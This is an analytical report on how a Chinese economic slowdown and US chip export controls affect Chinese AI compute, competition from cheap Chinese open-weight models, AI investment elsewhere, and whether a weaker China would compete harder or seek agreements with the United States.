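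Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or risk losing access to future chips. The interim final rule took effect before public comment, which BIS will accept until 19 January. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the rule's stated aim is to "undermine the ability" of companies from countries of concern to train advanced models on American chips. BIS can still grant licences, so the rule's effect depends on how many it grants and on what conditions.

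Within a week, before the answer was clear, Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. One executive complained that there was no guidance on how to apply for a licence, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Nvidia pauses server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries* (2026).

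SemiAnalysis has since counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled, as summarised in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis: US rule on Nov 19 closes remote-access loophole* (2026). That is about 9% of China's AI infrastructure budget for the year. The loss to Chinese AI may be smaller, because the contracts could cover several years, some of the customers may not be Chinese, and Nvidia may resume shipments once the licensing process is clear.

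SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese developers may move training to China and run finished models for users abroad. This would fit within the threshold, because a finished model can run on a few hundred chips, but it would put more pressure on China's scarce training-capable chips. Developers used to be able to get more compute by spending more on overseas rental. If BIS grants few licences, the rule will make rental another channel limited by permission. A slowdown would then affect China's total compute even less than it would have in October.

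### When money could become the tighter limit

Chip supply could grow faster than budgets. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT, China's largest memory maker, to raise its HBM capacity from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. In Epoch's optimistic scenario, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, 14 to 20 times its 2026 output.

The prices of Huawei's AI chips are not well known outside the industry. Epoch assumes about $20,000 for an Ascend 950DT, or $40,000 per H100-equivalent, which is 3.4 times as much as with Nvidia's B300. The Financial Times reported that Huawei's AI chip revenue could reach $12 billion this year, according to Wccftech's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China's AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout*. Spread over Epoch's 880,000 H100-equivalents, that revenue implies a much lower price of about $13,600 each.

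| Price per H100-equivalent | Cost of 12–18 million a year |
|---|---|
| $40,000 | $480–720 billion |
| $13,600 | $163–245 billion |
| $6,800 | $82–122 billion |

All these totals exceed the $70 billion that the earlier calculation allowed for processors in 2026. Budgets will grow, and at the lowest price they could probably keep up with the cost. At the highest price, China would run out of money well before it ran out of chips. In that case, a slowdown that left AI budgets 9% smaller would mean about 9% less compute, instead of no change.

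Chinese chips cost more per unit of work partly because SMIC can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits. It uses older machines that need several passes to print fine patterns, which is slower and creates more opportunities for defects. The share of processors without defects falls exponentially as their area grows. If there were 0.2 random defects per square centimetre, about 26% of 665-square-millimetre processors would have none, compared with 45% of 400-square-millimetre ones. The 910C and the 950 use roughly those sizes, respectively, and Epoch thinks Huawei chose the smaller one to waste less silicon. SMIC's transistors would also be only about half as dense as those of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips.

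The disadvantage varies by task. Epoch finds the 950DT and the B300 about equal on memory bandwidth per dollar, so Chinese chips may be competitive for generating answers, though not for training. The gap in arithmetic per dollar also used to be smaller. Huawei's earlier 910B had a third of the H100's performance at a third of its price, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*.

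The factories need money for years before they produce much. A memory maker must pay for buildings and machines, then run them at a loss while it learns to make fewer defective stacks. Private investors are reluctant to wait that long for an uncertain return, so much of the capital comes from the state. Beijing launched its three national chip funds in 2014, 2019 and 2024. If it keeps to a five-year interval, it will need money for a fourth around 2029, after several more years of slower growth in tax revenue. Chips would probably still have priority, but local governments, which often share the cost of new factories, have less money to spare.

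### Would a slowdown make export controls more effective?

The effects of an economic slowdown and export controls don't simply add up. In the example, once controls cut obtainable chips from 800 to 600, a 30% budget cut did no further harm. American officials therefore can't count on a slowdown to reinforce their controls while chips limit Chinese developers more than money does. A slowdown could even soften the controls' effect on some buyers, because financially weaker rivals would bid less for the remaining chips.

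A Chinese slowdown could prolong the chip shortage that export controls create, without making it worse today. China is trying to get around the controls by building its own chip industry, and a government with less money would build it more slowly. A financial crisis would have the clearest effect, because it could leave chip factories half-built.

Critics reply that export controls give Beijing a reason to spend more. *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*, from Hugging Face, an American company that hosts open-weight models, links stronger American controls to faster Chinese chip production. The timing fits, but Beijing was funding chipmakers long before the first AI chip controls in 2022. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, argues that China would create demand for its own chips anyway, for example by keeping American ones out of critical infrastructure, so selling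 more American chips would barely slow Huawei down.

The evidence from 2026 favours the Institute for Progress. Washington loosened its rules on the H200, yet Beijing limited orders and the foreign share of the market was on course to fall. Controls may well have originally convinced Beijing that American supply was unreliable, but it is now unlikely to stop subsidising chipmakers just because Washington permits a few more sales.

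CSIS, a Washington research institute, argued in *The AI Diffusion Framework* that an earlier American plan to license chip exports worldwide could encourage a rival set of chips and models led by China. BIS formally repealed most of that plan in November, but the new licences for five countries could give buyers in Malaysia a similar reason to seek other suppliers. For now they would find few Chinese chips to buy, because Huawei can't meet demand in China. The risk grows if Chinese memory production rises as fast as forecasters expect.

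### The cost of duplication

Export controls add to misallocation by leading China to devote capital and engineers to memory, chipmaking machines and software that already exist abroad in better and often cheaper forms. If Huawei's 1.5 million chips cost $20,000 each, buyers will pay $30 billion this year for processing power that would cost about $10 billion in Nvidia B300s. The extra $20 billion is roughly 0.1% of China's GDP. At the price implied by the Financial Times figure, the extra cost almost disappears, though subsidies may be hiding part of it.

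The chip fund adds relatively little to this. Spread over five years, its 344 billion yuan is less than 0.05% of GDP a year. Even if all of it were spent duplicating foreign technology, that would be far below the 2% of GDP that the IMF attributes to China's industrial policy as a whole. Self-sufficiency in chips is inefficient, but it isn't a major cause of the slowdown.

Some of the duplication is also insurance against losing access to foreign chips. Epoch estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to shocks in the semiconductor supply chain, and a country that expects to lose that access can reasonably pay more for its own chips. But this doesn't justify every project, because China has more than ten companies designing AI chips, and one or two strong alternatives to Nvidia would provide most of the insurance.

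### Why is the gap between models so small?

China has far fewer and weaker chips than the United States, so its best models should be years behind. The United States has received about seven times as much AI compute as China since 2022. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI, and at that rate a sevenfold gap takes a little over two years to close (ln 7 / ln 2.5 ≈ 2.1).

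The actual gap is much smaller. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka used general benchmark scores to place the best Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) found a longer lag in cybersecurity. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro a week after that estimate, so timing may explain part of the difference. Both comparisons leave out the stronger models that American companies keep for internal use.

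Efficiency is part of the explanation. Many Chinese models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which each piece of text passes through only a few of the model's many specialised parts, so a large model needs much less computation per word. Hugging Face argues that the chip shortage probably encouraged many such innovations. Better methods also help American companies, so efficiency alone can't close the gap. But followers benefit more, because they don't have to repeat the leaders' failed experiments. If the compute needed for a given result falls by two-thirds each year, a company that matches the result a year later needs only a third as many chips.

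A developer can also save computing by training its model on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation. In its *DeepSeek-R1* paper (2025), DeepSeek reported training a smaller model from Alibaba's Qwen family on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with R1. That model solved 72.6% of problems from a difficult mathematics competition. A Qwen model of the same size trained by trial and error, using much more computing, solved 47%. A developer can use a rival's model in the same way. Distillation is less useful for overtaking the leader, because somebody has to build the stronger model first and can then restrict access to it.

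How much a company gets out of its chips depends on the skill of its researchers, and China no longer depends on foreign universities to train them. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution found in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent* (2025) that more than half of the researchers behind DeepSeek's papers had never left China to study or work. Chip export controls don't affect this supply of researchers. A slowdown might help AI companies recruit, since graduates would have fewer good alternatives.

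Compute matters more once a model is finished. Each extra user and each AI agent needs processing power, and methods that make training cheaper don't remove that need. A developer with an excellent model and too few chips has to raise prices or turn customers away, as Zhipu's and MiniMax's price rises suggest. Export controls have therefore probably reduced how much Chinese companies can sell more than they have reduced the quality of their models.

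The gap may not stay at three months either. American companies increasingly use AI agents to do AI research, and a company with seven times as many chips can run many more agents. If that speeds up progress, followers will have to copy a leader that is moving faster and never makes some of its best models public. Chips would then affect capability much more than they have so far, and the November rule would matter more than its first few weeks suggest.

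## How would a Chinese slowdown affect AI investment in other countries?

A moderate Chinese slowdown would probably change AI investment elsewhere by no more than a few per cent. Surplus Chinese goods would make data centres slightly cheaper, and slower world growth would slightly reduce the revenue that pays for them. A Chinese financial crisis could do much more harm if it pulled down share prices around the world. Cheap Chinese models are already changing what foreign AI companies can charge, but China's growth rate has little effect on those models.

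### Surplus goods and tariffs

When Chinese households buy less, Chinese factories try to sell more abroad. Net exports added 1.6 percentage points to China's growth in 2025, up from an average of 0.4 points from 2022 to 2024, according to the IMF's *Staff Report for the 2025 Article IV Consultation*. Part of the reason is that inflation was lower in China than in its trading partners, which made Chinese goods more competitive on price.

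Data centres abroad gain if they buy goods that China has in surplus, most clearly batteries, which Chinese overcapacity has made cheaper. Memory chips, however, are in short supply. *Nvidia data centre revenue more than doubled to $89B* (Global News, 2026) reports that Nvidia warned of the shortage in August. By October, rising memory costs had begun to push up consumer goods prices in some rich countries, according to the IMF outlook covered in *IMF：全球经济增速较去年下调至3.1%，通胀风险重燃* (后, 2026). China's memory makers may add enough capacity by 2028 to end the shortage, but a slowdown now would not produce a glut.

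Cheaper Chinese power equipment would only slightly reduce the cost of a whole data centre. If batteries, transformers and other power equipment made up 10% of the cost, chips included, and Chinese surpluses cut their price by 20%, the data centre would cost 2% less. An American buyer would save almost nothing, because average US tariffs on Chinese goods were about 23 percentage points higher in December 2025 than in 2024, according to the IMF. If the price of equipment fell from 100 to 80, an extra 23% duty would raise it back to about 98. Most of the benefit would therefore go to Europe, the Gulf and South-East Asia.

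If a slowdown weakens demand for robots in China, Chinese robot makers will have more machines to sell abroad. Cheap robots help foreign factories but make it harder for foreign robot makers to raise money. Chinese robot makers can spread their costs over a large home market, which had about 2.03 million factory robots at work in 2024, more than five times as many as the United States, according to CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*.

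Cheap Chinese goods may benefit Europe as a whole at first. *The impact of China's industrial rise on the euro area* (Amicucci, Gnocato and colleagues, 2026), a study for the European Central Bank, simulated rising productivity in Chinese industries. In the simulation, cheaper imported goods and parts raised EU output in the short term, and inflation fell. The study did not model weaker Chinese demand, but that also lowers import prices. European producers face more competition in both cases, and Axios described Europe's car industry as close to a crisis.

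Canada and the EU have already put tariffs on Chinese electric cars. A wider trade dispute could cost AI companies more than cheap batteries save them, because China can restrict exports of rare earths, which electronics manufacturers need. In October 2025, China agreed to suspend new rare earth controls, but only for a year.

### How much do foreign chip firms still earn in China?

Export controls have already taken away most of the Chinese revenue that Nvidia could lose in a slowdown. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia's sales billed to China fell to $2.8 billion in the quarter to July 2025, from $3.7 billion a year earlier. The $2.8 billion was about 6% of Nvidia's revenue. Nvidia had designed a weaker chip, the H20, for Chinese customers. When Washington began to require a licence for it, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it no longer needed, and its licensed H20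 sales had reached only about $50 million by late 2025, according to Game Industry Library (2025).

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to October 2026, 103% more than a year before. It forecasts $130 billion for the next quarter and assumes no Chinese sales of data-centre processors, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Losing such sales in a Chinese slowdown therefore wouldn't lower the forecast. Nvidia also doesn't need Chinese revenue to fund its research, since its operating income of $77.5 billion in the latest quarter was more than eight times its operating expenses. Chinese companies still rent Nvidia chips in other countries, but the American rule of November 2026 threatens that business far more than slow growth does.

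Firms that sell chipmaking machines have more to lose. ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography equipment, earned more than a third of its revenue in China in 2024, when Chinese customers were stockpiling. An ordinary slowdown might not hurt such firms much, because Chinese investment in making electronic circuits rose by more than half in the first nine months of 2026 while overall investment fell. A crisis that left chip factories half-built would hurt them badly.

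Makers of memory and other components depend on China too. The United States and China account for more than three-quarters of net import demand for chips and other AI equipment, according to IMF figures reported in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (Kurtenbach, 2026). While memory is scarce, Samsung and SK Hynix could sell American customers the chips that Chinese customers stopped buying, and American data centres would pay a little less. If Chinese orders fell after the shortage ended, the Korean companies would be left with unsold chips.

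### World growth, share prices and Chinese savings

Several institutions have simulated how a Chinese slowdown would affect the world economy, but none of the simulations models AI, and all predate the current AI boom. Outlook Business' *China's Property Market Downturn Casts Shadow on Asia's Growth, Warns IMF* reports the IMF's 2023 simulation of a long property slump. The Bank of Spain published its own simulation in *The potential global effects and transmission channels of a slowdown* (2023). The consultancy Oxford Economics modelled a severe slump that began in real estate, then published scenarios that differed in how far financial trouble spread (Oxford Economics, 2024). Pain and Rusticelli (2022), of the OECD, combined a slowdown with a fall in share prices.

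| Simulation | Shock | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| IMF, in Outlook Business | Chinese GDP 1.6% lower by 2025 | World GDP 0.6% lower |
| Bank of Spain | Chinese growth 1 point lower for a time | Euro-area growth 0.1 points lower in the first year |
| Oxford Economics, first study | Chinese GDP 4% lower by 2026 | G7 GDP 0.2% lower |
| Oxford Economics, 2024 | Chinese growth below forecast | World GDP 0.7 to 1% lower by 2026 |
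| Pain and Rusticelli | Sharp slowdown, world share prices down 10%, higher risk premiums | World growth 1 point a year lower for two years |

The world totals look worse partly because they include China. It makes up a little under a fifth of the world economy, so its own loss accounts for about half of the IMF's 0.6%. Much of the rest falls on China's Asian neighbours and on countries that sell it raw materials. The G7 figure is more relevant to AI investment because AI spending is concentrated in the United States.

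If AI budgets fell by the same percentage as G7 output, a 0.2% loss of output would cut $1.5 billion from the $750 billion that the five biggest American spenders plan for 2026. Pain and Rusticelli's scenario is much harsher, with world output about 2% lower after two years. If AI budgets fell five times as much as output, the loss would be 10%, or $75 billion. Nvidia's sales grew by 20% in the last quarter. If the industry grew at that pace, it would make up the loss in about two months, but growth might be slower in a crisis.

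Share prices matter most to start-ups and other companies that pay for AI by selling shares, and less to Google and Microsoft, which can rely largely on their own profits.

A Chinese crisis would not necessarily bring down American share prices. Chinese developers have been defaulting since 2021, and the IMF judges that financial spillovers have been contained, although foreign investors hold some of the developers' debt, which the European Commission (2023) named as a possible route for contagion. China's technology companies are also small compared with America's. In January 2026 Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and Xiaomi were together worth $1.22 trillion, less than Tesla alone, according to CSIS. If all four lost half their value, their shareholders would lose about $610 billion.

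Disappointing profits from AI are a more direct threat to its funding than a Chinese slowdown. In January 2026 the IMF estimated that a correction in AI-linked shares would cut world growth by about 0.4 percentage points, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *IMF Sees AI Lifting Growth but Warns of Correction Risk*. A Chinese crisis could set off such a correction, but so could poor results from one large American company.

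A slow property slump in China, by contrast, probably makes borrowing a little cheaper for American AI companies, as long as it doesn't turn into a panic. Chinese housing investment fell from 12.3% of GDP in 2020 to 6.1% in 2025, while households went on saving. A country that saves more than it invests at home has to lend or invest the difference abroad. That difference, the current account surplus, rose from 1.4% of GDP in 2023 to 3.3% in 2025, or roughly $650 billion. Little of the money goes straight into AI, but it adds to the demand for foreign bonds and other assets, which holds interest rates down slightly.

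### Cheap Chinese models

*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) reports that Chinese developers charge far less than their foreign rivals and that most publish their models' weights. By March 2026, other developers had built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. A company can download a model with published weights, adapt it and run it on its own servers without paying the developer.

Cheaper models can shrink or enlarge the AI business, depending on how customers respond and why the price fell. For example, the price of an answer might fall by three-quarters because competition has reduced profits, or because a better method needs only a quarter of the computing power.

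| Customers' response | Revenue from models | Computing power used, if profits shrink | Computing power used, if the method improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| They buy twice as many answers | halves | doubles | halves |
| They buy eight times as many | doubles | rises eightfold | doubles |

A price war can therefore hurt companies that sell models while helping those that sell chips. Nvidia is expanding its family of open models in the hope of selling more chips, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), and it has agreed to buy the model-hosting company Hugging Face.

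American model developers have begun to lose some business. Fortune (2026) reported that Thomson Reuters has moved document-review work from Anthropic's Claude to a model it built on Qwen, and that the legal software company Harvey built its newest model on Moonshot's Kimi K3.

The best evidence about large users comes from a joint report by the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee. The committees spent seven months asking companies why they used Chinese models. They found that the models were cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best American ones, and that no American open-weight model matched them on price and performance.

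Airbnb uses Qwen models for about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and to summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Neither company has paid a Chinese developer, and some of the money they save on American models probably pays for servers in the United States, where Airbnb runs its models.

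The chairmen compare the models to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress had to spend $5 billion replacing. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports their warning that removing the models later would take years. But their own evidence suggests less dependence than that. DoorDash thinks it would need six months to replace one model that is built into a larger system.

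More important for investment, they also argue that much of China's progress comes from training on the answers of American models. If rivals can copy a new model within months and give the copy away, the original developer has less time to recover its costs.

A slowdown could increase or reduce this pressure. Weak demand at home gives Chinese developers a reason to look for users abroad, and they can serve them despite the chip shortage by releasing free weights that users run on their own chips. But developers that lose money need continued funding from investors or the state. The committees report that some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. Beijing may also keep its most sensitive models for domestic use, according to *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026). Foreign companies would then face less competition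 in the most expensive part of the market.

### What happened after DeepSeek's R1

Cheap Chinese AI has already alarmed investors once. In December 2024 DeepSeek said that the final training run for its V3 model had cost less than $6 million, excluding earlier experiments and the purchase of chips. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, which was built on V3. Many investors concluded that AI would need far fewer chips than they had thought. Nvidia's shares fell by 17% on 27 January, reducing its market value by almost $600 billion, the largest one-day loss for any company up to that time.

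American companies did not cut their spending. Alphabet, Google's parent company, said in early February that it would spend about $75 billion on capital expenditure in 2025. It raised the figure to $85 billion in July and ultimately spent about $91 billion. Meta had planned to spend $60 billion to $65 billion and spent about $72 billion. Nvidia's shares had recovered by June, and Nvidia (2025) reported that revenue in the quarter to October was 62% higher than a year earlier.

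Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, responded to the panic by citing the Jevons paradox, named after a Victorian economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. In the table, this is the case where customers buy eight times as many answers. R1 also uses more computing power per answer, because models of its kind write out long chains of reasoning before they reply. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, says DeepSeek's models are appealing because they are free, adaptable and good enough for many uses, rather than because they are the best available.

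The episode shows that a much cheaper model from China need not reduce investment elsewhere. It doesn't prove that DeepSeek raised American spending, which was already growing fast and might have grown as much without it. The result could be different if American companies' revenue stopped growing, because they would have to justify their spending to shareholders while competitors gave away similar products.

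### Does American investment depend on a race with China?

Companies give their shareholders reasons for AI spending other than the race with China that American politicians often describe, so a weaker China might not lead them to spend less. In November 2025, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, attributed its results to demand for computing power that "keeps accelerating and compounding" in both training and inference. Sundar Pichai of Google told investors in 2024 that spending too little on AI was a much greater risk than spending too much. He was worried about falling behind in a new technology, and the nearest competitors were American. CSIS attributes the willingness to spend so much to an expectation that frontier AI will soon make the economy far more productive.

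The same companies talk more about China when they want something from the government. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that America could lose the AI race if Chinese developers could train on copyrighted material and American ones could not. Huang argued for looser export controls by saying that strict ones would help Nvidia's Chinese rivals.

Neither set of statements is a reliable guide to motives, because each is suited to its audience. A chief executive who told shareholders that he was spending $100 billion to beat China would have trouble explaining how they would get their money back. A lobbyist who wants faster permits gains little by telling Congress about competition between American companies such as Google and Microsoft.

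American capital spending on AI rose quickly in 2023 and 2024, when most investors thought Chinese models were well behind, and kept rising after DeepSeek's R1 changed their minds. If fear of China had been the main cause, spending should have been much weaker before R1. More than half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue now comes from the largest cloud companies, which compete with each other for customers. Rivalry with China probably adds something to their budgets, but most of the spending would continue without it.

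### What a weaker China would change in Washington

Government support for AI depends more on China than private investment does. In September 2026 Congress advanced a bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). In November two senior House Republicans urged President Trump to back low-cost American models, citing China's growing dominance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. Such proposals would be harder to justify if Chinese developers stopped releasing good models, though companies could keep using the ones they had already downloaded.

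The Trump administration also used the race to argue for quicker permits. Its July 2025 AI plan, *Winning the Race*, called for faster approval of data centres and power lines. Without China as a rival, officials could still cite jobs and growth, but some projects might take longer. If a tenth of new American data centres opened six months late, about 5% of a year's construction would slip into the next year.

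The usual objection to slowing AI development is that China would overtake the United States. A visibly weaker China would make that objection less convincing and could increase support for limits on every American AI company. It would do little to persuade a single company to slow down on its own, because its customers could still move to an American competitor.

Washington would also have to see Chinese AI as weaker, and a poor economy doesn't guarantee that. In November 2026, a few days after China reported another steep fall in investment, the two committee chairmen warned against assuming that Chinese models were still six months behind in cybersecurity.

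## Would a weaker China compete harder or seek agreements?

A weaker China would probably both compete harder and seek agreements. The two main theories of how great powers respond to decline make opposite predictions, partly because they are based on different countries. China's own history is a better guide. Its leaders have rarely started wars to distract people from trouble at home, and have often settled disputes during such periods. But they have reacted harshly when they thought a rival was exploiting their weakness.

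### The case that decline makes countries dangerous

Many scholars expect war when a rising country overtakes an established one. The American political scientists Brands and Beckley (2021), in *China Is a Declining Power*, argue that a country whose position keeps improving should wait, because it will be stronger later. They think the danger comes when it stops rising. Their argument, which they expanded in the book *Danger Zone* (2022), has four steps:

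1. Fast growth gives a country a stronger military and larger ambitions, and alarms its rivals.
2. A long slowdown makes its leaders fear unrest at home and pressure from abroad.
3. Economic reform is slow and hurts powerful groups, so leaders look abroad for markets, resources and prestige.
4. If they expect to be weaker later, they prefer a confrontation now.

The two main cases are Germany and Japan. In 1914, Russia was adding 470,000 men to its army and Germany was on course to be hopelessly outmatched by 1916 or 1917, so the German chief of staff wanted to fight "while we still stand a chance of victory". Japan's growth fell from 6.1% a year between 1904 and 1919 to 1.8% in the 1920s, and it seized Manchuria in 1931. In 1941, with an American oil embargo threatening its expansion, Japan attacked the United States while it still had a military advantage in the Pacific.

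Beckley's *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures* covers a wider set of cases. Over a 150-year period, he found nearly a dozen great powers that had grown by at least 3.5% a year for a decade and whose average growth then fell by at least half over the next decade. He writes that none "quietly accepted a new normal of slower growth".

But his definition of expansion is broad enough to include Japan in the 1970s, which bought foreign companies and patrolled sea lanes up to 1,000 miles from its coast but attacked nobody. Beckley therefore adds two conditions that make violence more likely: a state that dominates the economy, and foreign markets that are closing. All five countries that met both conditions used military coercion or conquest. They were Imperial Russia, Imperial Japan, Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union and present-day Russia. Five cases are too few to separate the effects of these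 conditions from the effects of everything else those governments had in common.

### The case that declining powers pull back

MacDonald and Parent (2011), in *Graceful Decline?*, found that declining powers usually retrench by spending less on their armies, relying more on allies and avoiding disputes. In their view, a country that keeps all its old commitments with fewer resources gets drawn into conflicts it can't sustain, and more disciplined rivals take advantage.

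The Belfer Center's *Resurrecting Retrenchment*, two scholars' summary of their own research, covers 18 cases since 1870 in which a great power fell in the GDP ranking and stayed down for at least five years. Between 11 and 15 of those powers retrenched. Over five years, declining powers raised military spending by 2.2% on average, compared with 8.4% for other great powers, and they were 26% less likely to start a dispute. The faster they fell, the more they retrenched, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that sharp declines are the most dangerous. War broke out near the change in rank in one to four of the 18 cases, or 6 to 22%. That rate is low, but not very reassuring when both sides have nuclear weapons.

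In *Decline or Renewal?* (2019), the historian Philip Zelikow accepts their general argument but objects to measuring decline by GDP alone. He points out that this method leaves out Germany in 1914, whose leaders were deeply worried about Russia's growing strength, and that by this measure China has not declined since 1950, despite the famine of the Great Leap Forward and the chaos of the Cultural Revolution. He would rather study periods when a country's leaders were debating its decline, though he expects that many of those countries also retrenched. He adds that recovery can be dangerous too. Russia rebuilt its strength after Japan defeated it in 1905, and was then less willing to back down in 1914.

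### Do Chinese leaders start conflicts as a distraction?

Brands and Beckley suggest that a struggling government may use nationalism to win back support. Scholars call a war started mainly for that purpose a diversionary war. Fravel found in *The myth of Chinese diversionary war* (2023) that China has rarely, if ever, fought one. During and just after the Great Leap Forward, China settled border disputes with six neighbours. After the Tiananmen crackdown of 1989, it restored relations with several countries and signed more border agreements. In an earlier study, Fravel counted 17 settlements in 23 territorial disputes and found that leaders were more likely to compromise when they felt insecure at home. The political scientist Andrew Chubb found a similar pattern at sea between 1970 and 2015, according to Foreign Affairs' *Don't Panic About Taiwan* (2023).

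Insecurity can still lead China to use force. In 1962, when famine had weakened the country, China attacked India, which had been strengthening its positions along the disputed border. Fravel thinks Mao wanted to show that China was not weak. Zelikow sees China as generally more aggressive in those years, whereas Fravel gives more weight to the border settlements. Neither describes the war as an attempt to distract from problems at home.

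Some evidence suggests that China uses smaller disputes as distractions. Brookings' *Diversionary aggression in Chinese foreign policy* examines more than 3,000 interactions between China and the United States from 1990 to 2010. China was twice as likely to start a dispute with the United States when the Shanghai stock market fell by 5 to 15%. The paper suggests that falling share prices hurt the political elite, so the leader seeks popular support as protection against that elite. These disputes were mostly sabre-rattling, and China's diplomatic contacts with Washington quadrupled in the following month.

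The two findings are compatible because Fravel studied wars and territorial crises, while the Brookings work also counted minor quarrels. The Chinese public may not reward such behaviour, however. *Domestic Kindling, International Sparks?*, a survey experiment in China, tested whether discontent over the coronavirus or a slowdown increases support for aggression abroad, and found no evidence of the expected link.

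Chinese shares fell steeply between May and late October 2026, but Xi Jinping visited Washington in September and received President Trump in Shenzhen in November. One episode proves little, but it fits Fravel's account better than the idea of a leader seeking conflict.

### Does China fit either theory?

On official figures, China narrowly misses Beckley's definition of a peaking power, which requires economic growth to fall by 50%. Its growth averaged about 9.6% a year from 2006 to 2015 and about 5.6% from 2016 to 2025, a fall of 42%. If official figures overstated annual growth by one percentage point in the later decade only, the fall was 52% and China meets the definition.

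| | Brands and Beckley | MacDonald and Parent |
|---|---|---|
| Countries studied | Fast growers whose growth halves | Great powers that fall in the GDP ranking |
| Usual response | Expansion, sometimes by force | Lower spending and fewer disputes |
| Does China qualify? | Narrowly, if official growth is overstated | No, it is still clearly second |

China meets only one of Beckley's two conditions for violence. The state has a large role in its economy, but foreign markets are still open enough for its exports to grow fast. If more countries put up tariffs against its goods, China would come closer to meeting both.

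Neither theory was designed for a country with weak demand at home, booming exports and AI models only months behind the best. In 1914 German generals could name the year when Russia would be too strong. Chinese leaders, by contrast, can expect their chip supply to improve by 2030, which gives them a reason to wait. That could change if they came to believe that China was about to lose any chance of catching up with American AI. This is an inference from Brands and Beckley's logic, and there is no historical case to test it against.

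The theory also depends on what leaders believe. Ryan Hass, a former White House official, finds no public evidence that Chinese leaders think their country has peaked. He writes in *Organizing American Policy Around “Peak China” is a Bad Bet* (2024) that they see the United States as the declining power, and that Xi told American executives in 2024 that China would not peak. But no leader would announce that his country was declining, and Beckley notes that Xi has warned party members in internal speeches about a Soviet-style collapse.

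### Signs that China is competing harder

The Communist Party's proposals for the 2026 to 2030 plan put modern industry and technological self-reliance ahead of domestic demand. They also call for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips and other key technologies. The previous plan also put innovation first, so technology has kept its priority through the slowdown rather than gained it as a result.

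Defence spending follows a similar pattern. The official budget rose by 7.1 or 7.2% in every year from 2022 to 2025, or about 32% over the period, while GDP grew by about a fifth in current prices. Defence therefore rose as a share of the economy, though it was still about 1.3% by the official count, which leaves out some military spending. The budget had grown at a similar pace before the property bust, so this was neither a cutback nor a sudden build-up.

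There is less information on military purchases of AI. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, estimated that China's armed forces spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, or roughly 1% of the official defence budget. Another of its studies, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), found 2,857 AI-related contract awards in 2023 and 2024. Neither study tests whether the slowdown led the military to buy more AI. A slump might make private AI companies keener to find military customers, but that is a guess.

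### Signs that China is bargaining

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. Their AI talks in May ended with nothing signed, and the chips Washington had licensed for sale to China were still not reaching the country in September, according to Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*.

At the September summit in Washington, the US and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for AI-related incidents. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing military crises and extended their trade truce by two months, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026). At the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI and discussed tariff cuts covering roughly $60 billion, according to *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third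 Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026).

The two sides describe these agreements differently:

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" |
| Military AI | Humans always involved in military decisions that use AI | AI "always under human control" |

The names come from official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use it, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but China's statement did not. The difference is trivial, but it is a reason to treat American accounts of what China has accepted with caution.

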